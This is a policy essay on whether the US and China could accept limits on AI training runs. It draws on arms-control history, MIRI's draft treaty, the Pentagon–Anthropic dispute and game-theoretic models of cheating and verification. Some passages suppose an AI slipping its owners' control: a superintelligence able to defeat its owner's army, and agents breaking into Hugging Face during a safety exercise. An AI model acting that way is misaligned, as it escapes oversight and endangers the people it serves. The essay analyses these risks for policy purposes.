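Public spending is weaker evidence. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not follow Hegseth's memorandum, and that Washington has trimmed agencies and funds that its AI plans depend on. But as Hegseth pointed out, private companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in American AI. The government can therefore get better models without paying for most of their development, whereas it had to pay for all of the hydrogen bomb's development.

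### The Mythos episode

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic helps show how much officials value a particular model. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models, the most capable of their time, on classified government networks, and it won a $200 million defense contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human control. The Pentagon found these conditions unacceptable. In his memorandum, Hegseth had told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

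After talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the contractors learned that they did not have to remove the products immediately, although the outcome of the lawsuit could reverse this.

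Meanwhile Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in well-protected computer networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, continued to test it despite the restrictions. According to New York Times reporting summarized by Hindustan Times, the agency used Mythos to look for flaws in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in American systems would be much harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government compared giving it up completely to "unilateral disarmament", the same phrase Stanley used.

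The NSA evidently thought that no other available model would do this work as well as Mythos, or it could have switched suppliers and avoided an awkward exception. This does not mean the agency believed Mythos would win a war. It was using the model experimentally and testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks at all.

Hegseth was willing to lose a leading supplier over two conditions, which suggests that he considered its models replaceable, and the Pentagon did have other suppliers, including OpenAI. But he may instead have thought AI too important to let any company veto its use. The quarrel also began before officials had seen Mythos. The Air Force order was later softened, which suggests that some officials had come to value Anthropic's products more, or had at least discovered how hard they were to remove.

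### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Between 2024 and 2026 the two governments reached several understandings about AI:

| Date | Subject | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement agreed by both countries |
| May 2026 | A protocol on good practice, to keep the most powerful models from non-state groups | Announcement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
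| September 2026 | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents | American summary of the summit; the Chinese summary mentions continued dialogue |
| November 2026 | Humans always take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's account on television |

None of these would limit development. The nuclear statement of 2024 is a rule on use, and both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. The protocol of May 2026 concerns who else may get powerful models, so it protects the two leading countries' position, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the nuclear powers' position. Neither government endorsed the declaration on military AI at the REAIM summit, an international conference held in Spain in February 2026, even though it set out nonbinding principles for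 responsible use.

The incident channel of September 2026 was a response to a real problem, as nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise earlier that year. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a similar break-in across a border would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be. McGuire thought these modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

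War on the Rocks classes the September measures as confidence-building, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. They have no means of verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's research. The article considers an actual limit unlikely because great powers will be reluctant to constrain a technology that is changing quickly and whose military advantages are still unknown. Watts predicted the same for autonomous weapons in 2016. If this is right, governments can refuse a limit because they think AI might be decisive, even if they don't believe it will be.

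The understanding of November 2026 is the broadest of the four and the least documented. Trump and Xi met in China around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to approving the plan for a campaign. The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's earlier refusal, in its dispute with Anthropic, to promise not to use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may have objected only to a supplier setting the terms, but either way the agreement with Xi limits only how AI is used.

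At the same summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. That would include a limit on training. He called the technology almost completely good, but added that it had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it.

### A draft that would bind defense programs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would limit AI development directly. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a halt that could last for decades,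 led by the United States and China and extended to every other country.

The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The example model described at the start would take six times the permitted compute. Two models already in public use in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the limit. The draft would still let people use existing models.

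To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that rate, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the prohibited level.

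Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, so they also want to prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. They think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

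The limits apply to computation regardless of who owns the chips, so they would bind a defense laboratory as well as a company. Scher and colleagues describe exceptions only for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and they name secret state-backed projects among the main threats to the agreement. Armed forces could presumably keep the models they already had, but any military data center with more than 16 H100s would have to be monitored, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this access could expose sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement.

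Hendrycks and colleagues had already dismissed a voluntary moratorium because, without verification, each government would suspect the other of working in secret, and because armed forces want exactly the dangerous abilities that a moratorium would forbid. Scher and colleagues address the fear of cheating in detail, with chip tracking and inspections. They respond to military demand for AI mainly by hoping that leaders who understood the risk of extinction would give priority to preventing it. They acknowledge that in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding limits later. The talks and incident channel of 2026 are early steps of this kind.

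## Are training limits unlike earlier restraints?

President Trump has rejected any control on superintelligence, which would include a limit like the one MIRI drafted. Governments faced comparable choices about earlier weapons:

| Weapon and decision | Value officials saw beforehand | Substitute | What the limit covered | How others could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Low, but perhaps decisive later | Not needed | Use, for five years | Visible in war | Accepted; the main continental powers opposed renewal in 1907 |
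| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown | Ordinary shells | Use | Visible in war | Accepted; Germany evaded it in 1915 |
| Battleships, 1922 | Decisive at sea | None | Number and size | Visible in shipyards | Capped until 1936 |
| Submarines, 1921–22 | High for weaker navies | None they could afford | All submarines | Visible in shipyards | Refused |
| American hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Modest to own, intolerable if only Moscow had it | Atomic bombs, which the Joint Chiefs thought inadequate | Development, later only test explosions | Tests detectable from a distance | Refused |
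| Swedish atomic bomb, 1968 | High in 1954, much lower by 1965 | Assumed American protection | Building or acquiring | International inspection | Renounced |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Low in battle, high against cities | Nuclear weapons | Everything except defensive research | No reliable way | Renounced |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1972 | Useful against cities and rear areas | Nuclear weapons | Everything except protective and peaceful work | No reliable way | Signed, then expanded in secret |
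| American MIRVs, 1969–70 | Useful, not decisive | More submarines, stronger silos | Testing and deployment | Flight tests visible | Refused |
| American nuclear tests, 1996 | Low for existing weapons | Simulations, inspection of parts | All nuclear explosions | Larger explosions detectable | Signed and observed, never ratified |
| Landmines in five states near Russia | Modest | Allies and other weapons | Use and possession | Reports on stockpiles | Accepted; all five left in 2025–26 |

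Most of these decisions fit the rule that governments give up weapons they can replace. Nixon could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones, Sweden assumed the United States would protect it, and Clinton could use laboratory work instead of test explosions. But the Joint Chiefs had no substitute they trusted for the hydrogen bomb, and France had no substitute it could afford for the submarine.

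Ease of verification is a weaker predictor of whether governments accepted limits than a weapon's military value. Nixon gave up biological weapons although the United States could not verify what the Soviet Union was doing. American officials also refused limits on hydrogen bomb tests and MIRV flight tests, even though they could have monitored both from a distance.

The rule has exceptions. The naval powers thought battleships decisive and capped them anyway, though none gave them up. Nixon refused a MIRV ban despite having other ways to get through Soviet defenses. Soviet leaders, like Nixon, could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones, yet they expanded their biological weapons program.

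### The wider record

Scharre and Lamberth list historical attempts at arms control in an appendix, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. Of the 44 entries, 19 restrict only how armies use a weapon, and seven concern deployment. Six restrict development or testing, and they cover nuclear tests, nuclear-weapon-free zones, biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would make a seventh, but Scharre and Lamberth class it as a ban on proliferation.

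They rate all six development limits as successful or generally successful, whereas five of the nineteen rules on use failed outright. This is weaker evidence for a training limit than it appears. The ratings are generous, since biological weapons count as a general success despite the Soviet program. The limits also mostly bound governments that had finished developing the weapon or had little wish to own it. The nuclear-weapon-free zones cover Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia and the South Pacific, where no member has nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

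The list does not record military value, so it cannot directly test whether states keep the weapons they think decisive. The entries most likely to involve such weapons concern navies and nuclear arms. The great powers accepted limits on how many of these weapons they had, where they put them and how they tested them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of medium-range missiles, but no great power gave up its battle fleet or its nuclear arsenal.

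Both the list and the table above could mislead. Scharre and Lamberth's list covers treaties, conference proposals and a few unspoken understandings, so it omits the hydrogen bomb standstill and the MIRV ban. When a government rejects a limit internally, there is seldom a treaty to count, so the list makes states look more willing to accept limits than they were. The table has the opposite bias because it favors important weapons with a written record of official debate. Four of its eleven rows are American decisions of the nuclear age, so they are not independent tests.

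### Features that have a precedent

A training limit would restrict governments and companies from developing a technology that governments might think decisive, before anyone knew its value. Armies and companies would lose access to the same future models, and a government might have no substitute for them. Each of these features could make the limit unlike earlier restraints.

States have limited development before, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer precedent, because two rivals accepted it on equal terms and it covered weapons not yet deployed, such as missile defenses in space. A defense that stopped every missile would have given its owner something like the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But without one, both countries could still deter each other with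 missiles. Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaty a success during the Cold War, but it collapsed afterward.

States have also limited weapons they considered decisive, but only by capping them. The naval treaty set a maximum size for battleships and let navies keep smaller ones, and a training limit would similarly let governments keep their present models. But superintelligence would lie entirely above the limit, so a government that expected it to be decisive would be giving up the weapon it cared about most.

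The naval treaty also set a ratio that preserved the existing order of strength, whereas a single ceiling for all would let followers catch up with the leader. A ratio for AI would be hard to negotiate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what models can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which was ahead.

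The Hague conference of 1899 limited weapons of unknown value. Its ban on bombing from balloons lasted only five years, and its permanent ban on gas shells failed in the first major war. Scharre and Lamberth think bans on new weapons work better when they specify a weapon's purpose rather than technical details. Their example of success is the ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently. By contrast, the gas declaration specified projectiles, and Germany released its gas from canisters.

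A training limit of 10²⁴ operations is a technical threshold that will become less restrictive as training methods improve. Negotiators could not easily replace it with a rule about purpose, because developers train a general model for thousands of purposes at once.

### Civilian and military uses of the same models

Almost all military technologies have civilian counterparts, yet states have limited many of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies to find out when this overlap prevents agreement on limits. They examined how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military form from its civilian one, and how widely armed forces and industry use it.

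When the military and civilian forms of a technology look alike, inspectors need close access to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because any inspection thorough enough to be useful reveals too much.

Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, so the naval treaty needed no inspectors. Nuclear plants are harder to monitor because the same equipment can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Governments accepted inspections because the plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so an inspector learns little about its tanks or aircraft.

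Missiles became easier to limit. American and Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, it kept its missiles in silos, and the two countries could limit them without inspections.

Antisatellite weapons became harder to control, and talks on banning them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and American officials feared that inspections would expose their most sensitive satellites. Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless count these weapons as a success for unspoken restraint during the Cold War, so failed talks do not always lead to an unrestrained race.

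Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The United States could accept a treaty without them because it did not need biological weapons, so low perceived value can make up for poor verification. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what they own.

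Their forecast goes beyond their evidence. They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out technologies that merely improve other equipment, such as electricity. AI is at least partly that kind of technology. They also have in mind agreements that would ban military AI and permit civilian AI. If a training limit applied to everyone, inspectors would have to distinguish a very large training run from other work on the same chips, such as running finished models for customers, but they would not have to distinguish military AI from civilian AI.

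In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think governments could control the development of superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and governments could house it separately from the computers that run military AI. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computation. Hegseth's order to adopt new commercial models quickly adds to the difficulty by bringing frontier models into ordinary military work.

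A training limit on everyone would deny larger models to drug companies and software firms as well as to armies. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let its members keep nuclear power, and the naval treaty did not restrict merchant shipping. No restraint in the table required the great powers to give up so much civilian benefit. They might refuse a training limit to protect their economies, so a refusal would not by itself show that they think AI will decide wars.

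### No substitute

No great power in the table renounced a weapon that it considered decisive and could not replace. Whether a government thinks AI has a substitute depends on how much of the argument for AI's decisive military value it accepts. A country with a nuclear second-strike force can still rely on it unless it expects AI to defeat that force too.

Neither the table nor Scharre and Lamberth's list contains an accepted restraint with all the features of a training limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited unproven weapons that might have been decisive, but they had little civilian use and both countries had a substitute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited a decisive weapon that shares its materials with civilian power stations, but by 1968 everyone knew what the bomb could do, and many members had an ally to protect them. In 1949 the hydrogen bomb had all these features except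 civilian use, if the Joint Chiefs were right that atomic bombs were no substitute, and the United States refused to limit it.

Training limits may be possible even if no earlier restraint had the same combination of features. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. This preliminary working paper, written with AI assistance, compares AI with nuclear weapons and with chemical and biological ones, and rates AI as the hardest to control on all eight of its measures:

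- strategic value
- whether civilian and military uses can be separated
- verification
- effect on a country's reputation
- cost of entry
- substitutes
- time available to negotiate
- whether economic and military motives coincide

Training limits differ from earlier restraints in two further ways. A leading AI model brings prestige rather than the disgrace attached to germ weapons. Diplomats also had decades to agree on limits for earlier weapons, and took 68 years to get from the Geneva Protocol to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

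The score of eight out of eight is less impressive than it looks. Strategic value, inseparable uses and coinciding motives overlap, since all three partly measure AI's usefulness in both war and business. Dasdan treats germ weapons as observable, though American officials in 1969 had no way to detect production without inspections. Dasdan also treats conventional weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones, which the Joint Chiefs of 1950 would have disputed. The claim that AI is unobservable holds for a copied model file but much less for a giant data center.

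### Counting a general technology

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that treaties for counting and capping weapons cannot work for AI. They call the attempt a "category error" because AI is a general capability, like industry. The same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. They say that computing time, model files, skilled people and electricity are what matter, and that treaties cannot cap these. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument and that they edited it.

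Scharre and Lamberth agree that a promise of "no AI" would be as hopeless as a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But states did try to limit particular products of industrialization, including submarines, aircraft and poison gas. Some of those limits failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because the weapons were hard to define. This argument supports bans on particular uses of AI more than it supports training limits, which restrict the general technology itself.

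Nuclear inspection is a better reply. Inspectors count uranium and plutonium, which can be used in a power station or a bomb, and under a training limit they would count chips and computation. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also relies on tracking chips, since they want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to foreign data centers, and to control chips already in circulation. If officials can trace chips well enough for that, they should be able to trace them for a treaty, which could also give inspectors access inside China.

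Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls are useful even when some chips get through, but a treaty on a decisive weapon might not survive the same leaks. They can point to a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organizations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. Singapore also charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. Chips smuggled on this scale might not be enough to train a frontier model, but inspectors would need to know how many there were.

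Their other objections would also apply to weapons that are easy to count. They expect China to cheat while American courts enforce the treaty at home, and they think China wants limits because it is behind. The Joint Chiefs raised the first of these concerns about a MIRV moratorium, and Nixon had his own reason to refuse a limit that would help the country that was behind. These objections are serious, but they do not show that AI is a special case.

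### When believers would prefer a limit

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing to build AI is self-defeating if AI will be decisive, although people usually cite that prospect as a reason to race. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and they assume that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

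Under these assumptions, a rival that expects to lose has reason to attack the leader's data centers or chip factories before the project is finished. It could also steal the model, which would erase the lead. Better security against theft gives the rival more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

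A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead is decisive only if the leader's models improve extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. That speed would leave little time to develop ways to control the models, and a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. Even if the system obeyed, the few people who commanded it would have enormous power over their own country, which might end the democracy that an American project was supposed to defend.

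They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather keep a mutual limit than race, but will race if it expects the other to. The numbers below, from their example, show how one state values each outcome. The other state's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| The state's choice | Rival keeps the limit | Rival trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 10 | 0 |
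| Train in secret | 2 | 1 |

If the rival is honest, keeping the limit is better (10 against 2). If the rival cheats, training is better (1 against 0). Let q be the chance that the rival is honest. The state should keep the limit if

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

which holds when q is above 1/9. It would need to be only about 11 percent confident in its rival, which supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect.

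That low threshold depends on the table assigning a value of zero to being deceived, which makes it only slightly worse than an open race. Yet Katzke and Futerman describe being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case. If being deceived is worth −100 instead, the state needs to be 93 percent confident. They could reply that a race is nearly as bad, because it risks war and loss of control. If mutual racing is worth −90, the required confidence falls to 56 percent. Much therefore depends on how a government compares the danger of a race with the danger of being left behind, as it did for the hydrogen bomb.

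In another example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build. To change their decision, a treaty would only have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

A state can also hope to gain more from cheating if it can do so in secret. The table gives a state that trains alone a payoff of only 2 because it risks an attack and may lose control. But a state that cheats undetected against an honest rival faces no attack and has no competitor rushing it, so it might expect to build the system slowly and keep control. If each state values that outcome at 20, training in secret is better whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states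 cheat and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to keep the limit and get 10 each.

Detection can restore the limit. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheater early enough for its rival to resume training, so that both end up in a race worth 1. Against an honest rival, a state does better to keep the limit if

10 > d + 20(1 − d)

or when d is above about 53 percent. If the state values a secret victory at 100, d has to exceed about 91 percent. The more decisive a government thinks the weapon is, the better the inspectors have to be, for the same reason that a large gain from cheating undermines the treaties in Downs and colleagues' model.

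Dasdan treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma from the start, arguing that each developer does better to accelerate even if the others hold back. But Dasdan also says in the same paper that a race is so dangerous that winning it has a negative expected value. Both claims can be true only if the danger comes mainly from haste, so that a developer with no competitors could win safely. Katzke and Futerman would deny that such a project could stay secret for long, because its data centers would be so large.

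Two governments that believe AI will be decisive would therefore prefer a mutual limit if they also believe building it is very dangerous and each can probably catch the other cheating in time. A government that believes in the advantage but not the danger has the strongest reason to refuse a limit or cheat on it. Hegseth's memorandum describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and Trump calls superintelligence almost completely good, so both men are closer to that position than to Katzke and Futerman's.

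## What evidence could change the belief

Hegseth and Trump could be wrong about how much of an advantage AI will give the country that has it, and so could the people who doubt them. AI will give a country a decisive strategic advantage only if the country gets ahead in AI and stays ahead, turns its lead into military power before its rivals adapt, and keeps control of the AI throughout. Against a nuclear power, it also has to prevent retaliation or, as Patell and Guest (2026) put it in *Demonstrating Restraint*, bring the expected harm below an unacceptable level.

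If an official gives each of these four conditions an even chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole claim has about a 6 percent chance of being true. At 90 percent for each condition, the chance is about 66 percent. Strong evidence against any one condition is enough to defeat the claim, but establishing it requires strong evidence for all four.

### Whether a lead lasts

People who expect a lead to last usually expect AI to take over AI research. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thought this could make a lead of a few months decisive. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may have begun, because programming agents already do so much of the engineering at AI companies. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI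 outperforming people at most tasks.

The American lead over China in AI seems to have shrunk so far. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that people once assumed the lead was more than a year, and puts it at two to three months in 2026, despite American limits on chip exports. The article does not explain how anyone measured the lead, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how far a country can get ahead of everyone else. The same article reports that the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, and that other developers have built over 180,000 models from them. These numbers measure popularity, so an official would learn more from how many months the best open model trails the best closed one, and whether that gap is growing.

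But a short gap today could become a very large lead later, or no lasting lead at all. Suppose the leader automates its research three months before its rival, and progress becomes ten times as fast, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' scenario. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. If both then advance equally fast, the rival stays three months behind, but its models are as inferior as a 30-month gap would once have made them. However, some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect spies to steal any advantage.

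An official who doubts that a lead in AI will last should reconsider if the leading companies widen their lead over several generations of models while handing more of their research to AI. The evidence would be stronger if they also pulled away from domestic competitors, which can buy the same chips and hire similar staff. An official who expects a lead to last should reconsider if followers keep catching up within months even when AI does most of the leader's research.

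Either finding would require testing both public and unreleased models in ways that developers cannot prepare for. It would also have to account for the supply of chips. Running thousands of AI systems that do research takes many chips, so a shortage could leave China further behind even if its methods were as good.

### Whether a lead becomes military power in time

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment by a factor of ten, even without better robots. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, missiles and interceptors faster than its rivals could respond.

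The evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending. Administration, which includes finance, legal work and finding customers, takes another 21 to 22 percent. Pimpale thinks most of this work could be automated. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for production, including technicians, engineers and materials.

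These figures alone do not support a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects savings there too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its physical parts may cost a few thousand, because the maker has to recover the cost of design and testing from a small number of sales. The price of military products also covers extra paperwork and the wages of staff with security clearances.

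The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which Jim Mitre and others edited for RAND. An AI might produce a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, he argues, but someone still has to build the factories, and the armed forces then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people who make these decisions have different goals and information, and a more capable AI does not remove their disagreements.

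Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the problem on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy compared how fast a leading country turns progress in AI into an advantage with how fast other countries adapt. Rivals would notice a government filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defense, and could start on countermeasures. They might not notice if it used better AI to analyze satellite images and intercepted signals that it already collects.

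Slow adoption could waste a short lead. The Cipher Brief reports that the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. If that is still true despite Hegseth's order to deliver new models within 30 days, a lead of two or three months disappears before troops can use it. The article also argues that the armed forces need the newest models less than they need tested ones that suit the task.

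Cyberattacks may be an exception because they need no factories. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. Governments evidently combine cyberattacks with force, but these operations do not show how much AI contributed.

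Testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute let models attack simulated computer networks and record how far they get. A successful attack shows that a model can find weaknesses and combine many steps without help, but not that it could enter a military network whose design is secret, stay hidden from alert defenders, or cause damage that persists despite repairs. Winter-Levy adds that a simulation of an enemy's nuclear command network is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the real one. Testing malware on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

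Even good cyberweapons may not make war more attractive. Fearon points out that commanders who suspect an enemy has penetrated their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, including an attack. But if only one side could find all the intruders in its own networks and disable the other side's networks, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

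Military exercises could provide better evidence than tests of a model alone. If both sides adapt during the exercises and units that received the newest models only weeks before repeatedly beat units with year-old ones, an official should take the prospect of rapid gains more seriously. If the older models do nearly as well, or if training and ammunition decide most of the exercises, a short lead in AI is worth much less.

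### Whether a nuclear power could still retaliate

A country that can destroy an enemy's cities is hard to coerce even if it is poor. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet can do little to make it give up anything it cares about. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which governments bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker country may win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

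Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say the threat of retaliation played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Lalwani lists three ways a country could escape that threat. It could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles.

Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are very quiet in a noisy sea. Nuclear submarines have sometimes collided because neither crew detected the other. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale also suggests satellites that use pulses of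 light to find submarines as deep as 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that can reliably locate submarines could make a government less confident that it can retaliate.

A country whose submarines were being hunted would respond, perhaps by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines underwater, or keeping its submarines near home, where it can protect them. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put their submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

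The Cold War offers some evidence for both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States could never disarm it, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI may do more against mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles. An attacker can train software on pictures of the trucks, including some from public parades, and use it to search satellite images that human analysts have no time to examine. In most unclassified studies, the attacker then bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that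 precise conventional weapons could destroy the launchers, so the attacker would not have to use nuclear weapons first.

Cheap countermeasures also work here. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, drive the trucks faster or attack the satellites. Winter-Levy stresses that none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale replies that a country with much lower costs could add sensors and missiles faster than its rival could add trucks and silos.

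### Missile defense and command systems

Missile defense has long favored the attacker. Defenders have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Attackers can add decoys for less than defenders pay for interceptors. Winter-Levy writes that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

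Pimpale illustrates how AI could reverse this. If a missile costs $1 million, the defender loses the race when the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million and wins when it costs $100,000. But that would be a hundredfold fall in price, and the tenfold saving Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into the country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles.

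Command systems are the most uncertain part of the argument. The American one has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 meters underground, where a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Fearon expects governments that fear AI to disconnect more of their equipment from outside networks and to use codes that exist only on paper. He also thinks a cyberattack would probably disable a command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered.

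### The chance of destroying everything

A disarming attack is demanding. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 50 is p⁵⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of no retaliation if a command attack works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
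| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 54% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 98% |

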